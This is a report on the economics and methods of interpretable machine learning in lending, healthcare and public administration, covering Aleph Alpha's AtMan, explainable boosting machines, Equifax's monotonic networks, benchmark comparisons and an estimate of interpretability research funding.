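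France's experience is more discouraging because its law is the strictest. The family-benefits agency CNAF scores households to decide whose claims to check. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code and in 2023 published its analysis of two old versions. The agency withheld the version then in use because it said fraudsters might exploit it. The model was a logistic regression with about 40 variables, so CNAF, like the Dutch government, kept a fairly simple model secret.

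A public model may be easier to evade if it is easy to understand, which gives agencies that look for fraud a reason for secrecy that lenders and hospitals mostly lack. These agencies might therefore prefer an opaque model, though people can also learn to evade one by trial and error. They could instead show a readable model to an independent inspector without publishing it, and the SyRI judgment does not seem to rule this out.

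### What public buyers ask for

A government could still create demand through its contracts, even without a law. Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithms oblige suppliers to explain how a system works and to let the city audit it. They influenced model clauses for public buyers across the EU. The EU clauses for high-risk systems require a supplier to help the buyer explain individual results, including the key factors and the changes to the input that would have led to a different outcome. As in lending, a supplier can help explain results in this way with almost any model.

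No prominent tender seems to have required a model that is interpretable by design or offered a higher price for one. Nobody appears to have surveyed tenders systematically, and agencies don't always publish their specifications, so smaller examples may exist. Frontier laboratories have offered governments their general-purpose models at very low prices, which makes it harder for specialist companies to charge for interpretability.

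The clearest case of a public body choosing an interpretable model is Smart Check, a system Amsterdam developed itself to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. It used an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalized additive model. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city considered 15 characteristics of each applicant and spent roughly €500,000. Early tests showed a bias against people without Dutch nationality, which developers corrected. In a live pilot in 2023, the system showed new biases and performed no better than the city's caseworkers, so Amsterdam ended the project. Having a readable model helped the city discuss its design with outsiders but did not make the model useful. The software behind such models is free, so most of the money would have gone on people's time and not to a supplier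 that could reuse the lessons elsewhere.

### Aleph Alpha and AtMan

Aleph Alpha tried to build a business on explainable AI, which public buyers rarely require in their tenders. Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded the company in Heidelberg in 2019. It trained its own language models, Luminous, and offered governments and regulated companies European control and explanations of the models' answers.

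The explanations came from AtMan, a method that Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, developed at the company with researchers from several German institutions. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much weight to give each earlier word when it predicts the next one. AtMan first measures how surprising the model finds a particular answer. It then weakens the attention to one word of the input throughout the model and measures the surprise again:

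influence of word i = L(answer, with word i suppressed) − L(answer)

L is the cross-entropy, which rises as the model assigns the answer a lower probability. AtMan suppresses a word by multiplying its attention scores by 0.1. It repeats this for every word, so a 500-word input needs about 500 extra runs, many of which can happen in parallel.

In one example, the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the answer is "fries". The cross-entropy starts at 1.72, which means the model gives "fries" a probability of about 18%. "Burgers" gets the highest influence score, 14.2, so AtMan highlights it as the main reason for the answer. In images, an object usually covers several patches, and suppressing only one would hardly affect the model, so AtMan suppresses similar patches together.

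AtMan's main attraction was its low memory use. Rival methods traced influence backwards through the model, which took almost twice as much memory as producing the answer and made them expensive to offer to every customer. Deiseroth and colleagues report that AtMan also beat such methods on several measures of quality.

AtMan is still a post-hoc explanation method. If a language model recommends refusing a benefit, AtMan can highlight the sentence about the applicant's savings, but it can't show whether the model applied the savings rule correctly. It can also highlight the wrong text. In an illustration with three questions about one passage, it highlighted all of the expected answer for one question, part of it for another and none for the third.

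Even so, Aleph Alpha came closer than most companies to turning regulated demand into research on language models because, like Anthropic, it studied those models directly. Its researchers published their method and code, which anyone running an open model could use. This helped spread knowledge but did little to protect the company from competitors.

### Funding, customers and the turn of 2024

In late 2023 Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million of investment from large German companies and one of the country's richest people, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Rise and Pivot of Germany's One-Time AI Champion* (2024). German newspapers later reported that only about €110 million of this was paid for shares, and that most of the rest was research funding and future orders. The announced total therefore overstates what the company could spend on competing with American laboratories.

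SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that many of the company's customers are public bodies in the EU. Its public customers included the city of Heidelberg, which used the company's technology for a chatbot called Lumi, and the state of Baden-Württemberg, which tried it in F13, an assistant that summarises documents for civil servants. Neither tool decided anyone's benefits or taxes, so the legal duty to give reasons hardly applied to them.

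Those customers brought in very little money at first. Marchandon reports in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was less than €1 million. Even if all of that revenue had paid for explanations, it would have equaled only about 0.2% of the investment announced that year.

In August 2024 Aleph Alpha shifted its focus to PhariaAI, software that helps businesses and governments run and manage AI models, including other developers' models. The company still promised deployment that was "transparent, auditable" and compliant with customers' own standards. It also released two language models, but at 7 billion parameters each, they were far too small to compete with the leading systems of the time. Luminous is now obsolete, although it ranked near the top of a Stanford University transparency index until at least May 2024, according to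 the European Open Source AI Index.

### Why it stopped competing on models

Andrulis blamed the cost of competing. "Just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," he said in an interview carried by Fortune (2024). In remarks reported in BeBeez's *It's not hard to wire a lot of money to Nvidia* (2024), he argued that companies such as Google and Microsoft do not need a return on language models because the models strengthen their existing businesses. In early 2025 he said that models celebrated six months earlier were "worth zero".

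People close to the company told Fortune that slow decisions had held it back, which is a less flattering explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since delays hurt a small company more when its rivals spend more. But founders have an obvious reason to prefer the first account, and former colleagues and investors may also have reasons to prefer theirs.

The later success of other companies suggests that high costs only partly explain Aleph Alpha's difficulties. Investors are still funding European models: France's Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models for customers to run on their own computers, reported $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025. Its customers include the kind of governments and regulated businesses that Aleph Alpha wanted, but that spent little on Aleph Alpha's models.

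Aleph Alpha's customers may not have valued explanations enough. The evidence is indirect, because the company's latest published accounts cover 2023, when AtMan was new. Poor sales could also reflect weaker models or a weak sales team. But an agency that needed explanations might have accepted a somewhat weaker model to get them, and few customers seem to have done so. The cost of computing probably explains why Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build frontier models, and weak demand for explanations helps explain why it had no profitable niche to turn to instead.

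### What governments are paying for in 2026

Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced plans to merge in April 2026 and signed a definitive agreement on September 16. The combined company will use Cohere's name, and *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (dpa-AFX, 2026) calls the deal a takeover in practice. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and has since left. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, says the company spent the past year on specialised models for governments and regulated industries, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*. Aleph Alpha therefore still makes models but no longer tries to match the leading ones by itself.

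The companies mostly advertise sovereignty, meaning that customers control their own data and do not depend on a foreign supplier. A government can have complete control over a model without understanding how it works. In Schwarz Digits' April announcement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), Scheer mentions transparency once, alongside sovereignty and compliance, and nobody mentions explaining a model's answers.

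Some of the knowledge behind AtMan may still spread. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre, and Weinbach, one of the three researchers who contributed equally to AtMan, will become Cohere's chief research officer. If Cohere chooses to fund explanation research, he would have far more computing power for it.

Much more money is available now than Aleph Alpha ever earned from explanations. In October 2026 Cohere announced a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, though it has confirmed only a first instalment, according to *Cohere* (2026), an article in Digital-Magazin. The Canadian government contributed about €1 billion, according to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026). In November Germany decided to buy a stake with special rights for a symbolic one euro, and it is considering a much larger investment. In return Cohere has promised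 to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. The digital ministry has not mentioned any promise to make the models interpretable.

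## The interpretable models these sectors have produced

Lenders, hospitals and governments rarely pay extra for interpretable models, but researchers working on their problems have produced good ones. On many classification tasks, the best additive models are about as accurate as large ensembles of decision trees. Pretrained models for tabular data have since become more accurate than both, and researchers are trying to make those interpretable too.

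### How an additive model works

A generalized additive model calculates its score like this:

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the facts about an applicant or patient, and b₀ is a starting value. Each f is a curve that turns one fact into an amount to add or subtract. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the score is usually in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The probability of default is then 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

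Statisticians have used these models since the 1980s, but their curves were often too smooth to compete with newer methods. Microsoft researchers developed a more accurate version, the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software. It builds the curves in small steps:

1. The algorithm starts with flat curves. It fits a very small decision tree to the errors using only the first fact, such as income, and adds a small fraction of the result to the income curve.

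2. It does the same for the next fact, and keeps cycling through all of them. Because each step is tiny, the order hardly matters, and overlapping facts such as income and rent share the effect.

3. It repeats the process on random samples of the data and averages the curves. The differences between samples show which parts of a curve are uncertain.

4. It checks pairs of facts for patterns in the remaining errors and adds the strongest few pairs to the model. A person can read each pair as a coloured grid.

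For the best accuracy, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 cycles and 100 random samples, so training takes longer than for similar methods. Prediction is very fast because the model only looks up each input in a table and adds the results.

### From a score to the reasons for refusal

Suppose a bank uses an additive model to assess the applicant with a steady job, high debts and two missed payments. The numbers are invented, and positive ones raise the risk of default. The starting value is −2.2, which on its own means a 10% risk.

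| Term | This applicant | Average for people who just passed | Gap | Best possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Debts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Missed payments | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Length of credit history | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Debts and missed payments together | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The applicant's score is −2.2 − 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.4, which corresponds to a 40% risk of default. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%.

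To find the reasons, the bank can compare the applicant with people who just passed, whose average score of −1.6 means a 17% risk. The largest gap is 0.7, for missed payments. Debts have a gap of 0.3, and so does the pair, which combines missed payments and debts. If the bank splits the pair's gap equally between them, missed payments account for 0.85, debts for 0.45 and credit history for 0.1. The applicant's job scores better than the reference group's average, so it can't be a reason.

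Many lenders instead compare the applicant's score on each factor with the best possible score, a method called "points below maximum". *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an industry standard. Under this method, credit history would be the main reason for this refusal, with a gap of 1.6, ahead of missed payments at 1.35 and debts at 1.25. That would be accurate but not very useful to the applicant, who cannot quickly build a 25-year credit history.

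The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two methods for choosing which reasons to give a rejected applicant. Points below maximum isn't one of them, so lenders who use it must rely on its results being similar enough to those of either method. The commentary also doesn't explain how to divide the effect of a pair of features between two reasons, so a bank whose additive model includes such pairs has to choose its own rule.

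### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The researchers still considered the networks too risky to use, because of what they had found in a less accurate model.

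That model was a set of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home. The researchers could have corrected a neural network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what other errors it had. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight for asthma directly.

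*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the project's data with an additive model. The data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each, such as age, temperature and blood-test results. The model used all 46 facts and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of facts. In this model, too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could see this on a graph. The doctor could then set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing any other term.

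The graphs also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive treatment. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the 1990s neural network had learned the chest pain pattern too. The heart-rate graph had a gap between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the records coded every normal heart rate as zero.

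The additive model was also slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Much of its lead over logistic regression came from learning its own curves. When the researchers made it use age bands and other ranges that medical experts had chosen, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

Someone still has to know how to repair a bad term. No one can tell from the records how many patients with asthma would have died without intensive care, because hospitals rarely withheld it. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model might not help, since the model could learn the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

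Larger models are also harder to check. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. With an AUC of 0.783, it was as accurate as boosted trees (sets of trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones). But it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine carefully. The researchers suggest sorting the terms by their effect on each patient's predicted risk, since usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. This explains individual predictions well, but a dangerous term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed for a long time.

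### Neural networks that move in one direction

The credit bureau Equifax tried to make neural networks easier to explain. In an ordinary network, a fact about an applicant influences the score along many paths, and its effect along each path depends on the product of that path's weights. If some paths raise the score and others lower it, another missed payment could lower one applicant's score and raise another's.

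Equifax's NeuroDecision prevents this by making the network monotonic, meaning each input can push the score in only one direction. The company's *Explainable AI in Practice* (2020) describes the method. Developers first arrange every input so that a higher value should improve the score. During training, they penalise any path whose weights multiply to a negative number. Once no negative paths remain, raising an input cannot lower the score.

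Default risk doesn't always move in one direction as an input increases. For instance, people who use about 10% to 20% of their credit-card limit default less often than people who use almost none or most of it. Equifax splits card use into two inputs at 10%, so that predicted risk falls as use increases below that point and rises as use increases above it.

A monotonic network is still harder to interpret than an additive model. A lender knows that another missed payment cannot raise an applicant's score, but how much it lowers the score depends on the applicant's other data. The lender therefore needs a method such as SHAP or points below maximum to choose the reasons for a refusal. The monotonic constraint makes those reasons more sensible, because no factor can count in the applicant's favour when the applicant is compared with the best possible values.

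Equifax tested NeuroDecision in Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out financial products under supervision with fewer legal burdens. This is about as close to a deliberately created protected niche as interpretable AI has come. The test used three years of data on consumer loans from Sabadell, one of Spain's largest banks. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) gives the improvement in predictive power over logistic regression, measured on loans from a later period:

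| Model | Improvement |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.5% |
| Monotonic XGBoost | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 1.3% |

The unconstrained XGBoost model, a set of boosted trees, sometimes gave people a better score for spending more days in default. Making it monotonic stopped this and reduced its improvement by only 0.9 percentage points. The Bank of Spain, which supervised the test, concluded that monotonic models could give lenders a similarly explainable alternative to logistic regression. Equifax's own results favour monotonic XGBoost, which is free, even though Equifax has a product to sell.

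The gains have not always carried over to other borrowers. In an earlier British test, NeuroDecision slightly outperformed a working scorecard on later applications from low-risk borrowers. Its Gini coefficient (twice the AUC, minus one) was 56.5 out of 100, compared with 55.8 for the scorecard. On later applications from high-risk borrowers it did worse, at 30.5 compared with 32.9, although Equifax warns that this result may be unreliable.

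McBurnett and colleagues, who worked at Equifax, also tested whether a simple model could explain a NeuroDecision score. They built a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs and compared the reasons from the two models. For 95% of consumers, the reasons or their order differed. One person had lost the most points for accounts in collection, but the simple model's main reason was credit-card use.

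This is a good argument against explaining one model with another, but the test was strict, since any change in the order of the top reasons counted as a mismatch. The logistic regression also seems to have been trained to predict defaults, whereas a better stand-in would have been trained to reproduce the network's scores.

### Better scorecards and the FICO challenge

Researchers have also improved the traditional scorecard without making it more complicated. Developers usually fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, which can reduce accuracy. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a method called RiskSLIM that searches directly for the best small scorecard. It minimises:

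average prediction error + C × number of factors used

Each factor must have a whole number of points, for example between −5 and 5. C determines how much a factor must improve the predictions to be included.

Thirty possible factors with 11 possible values each allow about 10³¹ different scorecards. RiskSLIM uses integer programming, a mathematical technique that can rule out large groups of scorecards without checking each one. If the search finishes, it proves that no better scorecard exists within those limits. Researchers used RiskSLIM to create 2HELPS2B, which estimates hospital patients' risk of seizures by adding up points for six findings.

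In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition for models that were accurate and explainable. Teams had to predict who would repay, using anonymised data on homeowners who had applied to borrow between $5,000 and $150,000 against their homes. The judges considered how long the explanations took to go through and how useful they were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction. FICO named winners from IBM, Duke University and New York University.

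IBM's team used short rules that a person could read. Duke's team, which included Rudin, entered an additive model with two layers. The first layer combined related facts from the credit report into a few smaller scores, and the second combined those into an overall risk. The team found that the best opaque models were less than one percentage point more accurate than its interpretable models.

That result supports Rudin's view that interpretability often does not require giving up accuracy. But FICO had already turned each applicant's credit history into a short list of informative facts, one of which was an estimate of credit risk. Much of the difficult modelling may therefore have happened before the competition started.

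### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, after preprocessing. Preprocessing can include reducing a long payment history to a few useful facts, such as the number of missed payments in the past year.

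Results from lenders fit this claim fairly well. Equifax attributes the small gains in the Spanish test partly to the strength of the original logistic regression and the nearly linear effects of the most important variables. Pratama and Tseng describe a decade of research in which tree ensembles beat logistic regression in credit scoring by a "material but not overwhelming" margin. The gap was larger in their own experiment, which used a public dataset with fairly basic information about each loan.

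Additive models look stronger than logistic regression in broader tests. When Nori and colleagues released the explainable boosting machine, it had or tied for the highest AUC on four of five datasets. But they were testing their own method, they used default settings, and one dataset had only 303 rows.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of many models on four collections of classification datasets. The table shows average accuracy for some of the models.

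| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| XGBoost | 84.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The explainable boosting machine was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than CatBoost, another form of boosted trees, and 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2, a pretrained tabular model, when the four collections are weighted by their number of datasets. It roughly matched CatBoost on two of the collections, and most of the overall gap came from TALENT.

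Additive models did worse when predicting a number instead of a category. On 119 regression tasks from TALENT, the explainable boosting machine's typical error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's. A hospital that wants to predict the length of a patient's stay may therefore lose more accuracy by choosing an additive model than a lender that wants to predict default.

Other studies find that pretrained models now outperform boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025) puts their usual advantage at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. But it adds that boosted trees may still be better for large, well-labelled datasets from a single field, because they are simpler and need less computing power.

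Large lenders often have that kind of data. Eisenberg and colleagues trained every model on at most 1,600 rows, whereas McBurnett and colleagues used data on 200,000 consumers for one car-loan model. It is hard to know how the ranking would change with that much data, because boosted trees and additive models would both have more to learn from.

Rudin's claim therefore holds up reasonably well against the boosted trees that were the main competition in 2018. It looks weaker against the best pretrained models of 2026, at least on small datasets. A lender with good data might lose very little by choosing an additive model, but it should test this on its own loans.

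### Opening up pretrained tabular models

A pretrained tabular model learns from a huge number of tables before anyone uses it. A hospital can then give it a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's data, and get a prediction without training the model again. The model infers the pattern from the table, much as a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Its many layers of calculation make it difficult to say how any one fact affected the prediction.

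Eisenberg and colleagues designed a method called TICL³ that uses a pretrained model to build a simple formula for each case. For a loan applicant, it would work as follows:

1. TabICLv2 predicts the outcome for every past applicant, without seeing that applicant's real outcome.

2. TICL³ fits one linear formula to all these predictions.

3. It finds the 400 past applicants whom TabICLv2 represents internally as most similar to the new one.

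4. It fits a second linear formula to the errors that the first one made on those 400 people, giving more weight to the closest matches.

5. It adds the two formulas together and uses the result to make the prediction.

Each fact's contribution is its weight in the combined formula multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. These contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the score, so the explanation comes from the same calculation as the prediction and always matches it.

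TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average, but beat CatBoost on 266 of the 386 classification tests. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was 76% accurate, and adding the second formula, the personal correction, raised this to 90%.

The correction also makes the model harder to inspect as a whole. A bank could print one additive model and show it to a regulator, but TICL³ creates a different formula for every applicant, and even the baseline can change. Two people with the same number of missed payments might have their scores lowered by different amounts, and a small change in one person's income could change their set of neighbours.

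The formula also does not show why TabICLv2 treated those 400 people as similar, so a fact with a weight of zero may still have affected the result by helping to determine who was selected. A lender that gave only the formula's largest terms as reasons could miss this influence.

Eisenberg and colleagues also created artificial datasets where they knew which facts determined the outcome, and scored each method on how well it identified those facts, with 1 as a perfect score. TICL³ averaged 0.54, better than the other interpretable models, but LIME averaged 0.71 when it was used to explain TabICLv2's predictions afterwards. The comparison isn't entirely direct, because LIME was explaining a different model and doesn't make predictions itself. Still, it shows that an explanation can match a model's formula exactly and yet be worse at identifying the facts that determine the outcome.

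A faster version of TICL³ prepares its formulas in advance. It was almost as accurate as the original, but for 44% of predictions on real data it gave every fact a weight of zero, so there was nothing to explain those predictions with.

KernelICL predicts from a weighted set of past cases, so a doctor could see which earlier patients most influenced a prediction, but not which facts about them did. ShapPFN predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each fact, but the neural network that calculates those contributions is still hard to follow.

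Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, avoid pretrained models altogether. Their method divides the data with a tree and makes predictions in each part by comparing cases. It had the best overall results of 32 methods on 100 regression datasets and beat boosted trees across 200 classification datasets. To show which facts matter, it uses a matrix:

M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how much the prediction changes when each fact changes slightly. Large values on the diagonal of M identify influential facts, and large off-diagonal values identify pairs of facts whose effects tend to occur together. This helps a developer, but it doesn't give an applicant a sum that leads to the decision.

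### Which of this knowledge is open?

The knowledge from these projects takes several forms, and most of it is available to outsiders.

| Type | Examples | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Additive models, RiskSLIM, TICL³ | Anyone who can understand the published research |
| Software | InterpretML, monotonic XGBoost | Anyone |
| Trained people | FICO competitors, scorecard developers | Whoever employs them |
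| Standards | Regulation B's methods for choosing reasons, points below maximum | Anyone |
| Patents | NeuroDecision | Equifax and anyone it permits |

InterpretML includes the explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that Amsterdam used for its welfare project. InterpretML's MIT licence lets companies use and change the code in commercial products. This makes the model cheap for newcomers to try, but new users add nothing to the developers' budget.

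The FICO competition helped train people as well as compare methods. Its entrants included two undergraduates from a summer research programme, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. IBM later released free explanation software with a tutorial based on the same loan data, so people who hadn't taken part could also learn from the competition.

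The standards are public, but they only help a lender choose reasons once it has a score. No agreed test lets a buyer compare the interpretability of an additive model with that of a monotonic network.

Credit bureaus have kept more control over their own methods. Equifax (2018) announced a US patent for NeuroDecision, and according to Equifax's *EFX.AI*, the company has obtained or applied for patents on explainable neural networks, boosted trees and random forests. A patent makes the method public but lets its owner stop others from using it, usually for 20 years from the application.

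Some of the most valuable knowledge is not in patents or papers. In its British test, Equifax had to work out how to handle each kind of missing entry in its credit files. A blank could mean that someone had never applied for credit, that the bureau had no information, or that a ratio had a zero denominator. Rudin's argument depends on such careful preparation, but the people who know how to do it mostly work for the companies that own the data.

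## How much learning the demand can pay for

Lenders, hospitals and governments together probably pay for about $4 million a year of interpretability research that is useful outside their own sectors. Several assumptions behind that figure are guesses, and the plausible range is about $150,000 to $120 million. Even the top of that range is tiny compared with what frontier laboratories earn. But interpretable models also get cheaper as the rest of the AI industry learns, so how much these sectors spend may matter less than how much of that learning they can use.

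### A formula for the money

The estimate multiplies four numbers for each sector:

F = S × p × r × g

S is what the sector spends each year on models that help it make decisions. A share p of S is what buyers pay for interpretability and would not otherwise have spent. Suppliers put a share r of that revenue into research, and a share g of the research is useful outside the sector.

Suppose a lender pays $1 million for a credit model, including $50,000 for interpretability. The supplier spends 10% of that $50,000, or $5,000, on research. If a fifth of the research is useful outside credit, F is $1,000.

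| | Credit | Medicine | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, yearly spending on decision models | $2.5 billion to $10 billion | $390 million to $3.9 billion | $300 million to $3 billion |
| p, share paid for interpretability | 1% to 10% | 1% to 5% | 1% to 10% |
| r, share of revenue put into research | 8% to 24% | 8% to 24% | 8% to 24% |
| g, share of research useful elsewhere | 5% to 25% | 10% to 50% | 10% to 50% |
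| F, low case | $100,000 | $31,000 | $24,000 |
| F, high case | $60 million | $23 million | $36 million |

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. A reasonable middle value is the geometric mean of the two cases (the square root of their product), which is $2.4 million for credit and $0.9 million each for medicine and government.

### Spending on decision models

Credit has the best data because FICO, the largest American credit-scoring company, publishes accounts. FICO (2026) reports revenue of $1,878 million for the nine months to June 30, 2026, and Zacks Equity Research's *FICO Q4 Earnings Beat on Scores, Pricing and Software Growth* reports $657 million for the following quarter. The low case for S is the total for the financial year, about $2.5 billion. This includes some revenue from products other than credit models, such as fraud detection and consumer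 subscriptions, but leaves out the credit bureaus, FICO's other rivals and the staff who build models inside banks. The high case assumes that including them would quadruple the total.

The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, and about 65% of those in the 2023 survey used predictive models, which suggests around 3,900 buyers. Hospitals don't publish what they spend on these models, so the range for S assumes that each buyer spends between $100,000 and $1 million a year.

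The estimate for government assumes that public bodies in Europe and North America commission between 500 and 5,000 decision systems a year at $600,000 each. That price is based on Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, which cost roughly €500,000 (somewhat under $600,000). The true number of new systems could be near the bottom of the range, because the 433 AI systems that auditors counted in Dutch central government had built up over several years.

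The credit and hospital figures are mostly American. Adding other countries might double or triple the total, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about p.

### What buyers pay for interpretability

Nobody seems to have measured p. A good survey would ask lenders how much more they would pay for an interpretable model than for an equally accurate opaque one with free SHAP explanations. Many lenders could answer zero.

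The high case for credit, 10% or $1 billion a year, is generous. It has to include money that lenders spend testing and documenting explanations of opaque models. The maximum for medicine is lower because hospitals often take whatever models come with their records system. Governments have stronger legal reasons to pay, but their tenders don't seem to reflect this.

Consultancies publish totals for an "explainable AI market", often in the billions of dollars, but these can't be used to estimate p. The totals usually include all revenue from products that come with some kind of explanation. If a bank buys a $1 million fraud system that includes SHAP, the whole $1 million may count, even if the bank would have bought the system without SHAP. Consultancies rarely disclose enough about their methods for anyone to subtract such sales.

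Two recent companies show how broad the label can be. The startup geniosAI raised $19.1 million to sell financial firms analysis that preserves the assumptions, calculations and review decisions behind each result, according to PYMNTS's *geniosAI Raises $19.1 Million to Bring Traceable AI Analysis to Financial Institutions*. JEEN AI, an Israeli company with $25 million of funding, sells security controls, checks on answers and a human approval step. It does not build models, as i24NEWS's *When AI makes the call, who takes the blame* reports. At Maccabi, a large Israeli health insurer and provider, JEEN AI's system summarises a patient's case and gives a doctor a recommendation with a confidence level and supporting references.

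Both companies would count toward a market total for explainable AI, and both have customers in the protected sectors. But those customers are paying for a record of how a result was produced and who approved it. They learn nothing about how the underlying model works, and neither product requires anyone to find out.

Government statistics can have the same problem. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites a keyword-based count of more than $5 billion for AI research in the Pentagon's 2021 budget request. It warns that a drone project might include hardware costs in its AI budget, although the AI software is a much smaller part.

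### From revenue to research

FICO spent about $209 million, or 8% of its revenue, on research and development in its 2026 financial year. The low case for r uses that 8%. The high case is 24%, which assumes that all of this research was for FICO's software business, which brought in about $883 million. The estimate uses the same range for medicine and government because comparable accounts are harder to find. The range is probably too high for government, since projects like Smart Check spend most of their money on staff time.

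Selling credit scores pays for little development. In the 2025 financial year, FICO's scores brought in $1,169 million in revenue, and the costs assigned to that part of the business were $142 million, according to the company's *Segment Information*. Even if all of those costs had been for research, they would have been only 12% of score revenue.

Score revenue then rose by about 41% in 2026, while FICO's research spending rose by about 11%. Most of the extra revenue came from higher prices. Zacks Equity Research reports that revenue from scores for new mortgages rose 72% in the last quarter, even though lenders bought fewer of them. The average price of those scores must have risen by more than 80%. Lenders spent much more on a fairly readable kind of model, but FICO gained very little new experience in building one.

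The last input, g, is also a guess. Credit has the lowest range because the bureaus keep control of much of what they know. Researchers in medicine and public administration publish more, so other sectors can use more of their work. If g counted only research that helps people understand language models, it would be lower in all three sectors.

With these inputs, each dollar a lender spends on interpretability pays for between 0.4 and 6 cents of research useful outside credit. In medicine and government, the figure is between 0.8 and 12 cents. Protected demand is therefore an inefficient way to fund general research, although buyers also get a model for their money.

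### DARPA's explainable AI programme

A government can also pay for the research directly. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran a four-year programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its budget for the 2017 financial year was $11.1 million, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These amounts total about $73 million, before any spending in 2021.

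At $4 million a year, the three protected sectors would need more than 17 years to match that sum. But this comparison favors DARPA, because it counts all of the agency's research and only the part of the sectors' research that is useful elsewhere. If we leave out g and count all of the sectors' research, the middle estimate is about $30 million a year, more than DARPA planned to spend even in 2020. The sectors may therefore fund as much interpretability research as DARPA did, but most of the benefit would stay within the sectors.

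Some of DARPA's research was also hard to reuse. The agency paid for work on making neural networks more interpretable, building models that were interpretable from the start, and explaining existing opaque models. Teams tested their work on data analysis and autonomous systems, according to XAITK, a website about the programme's tools. Credit and medicine were not among the main test areas.

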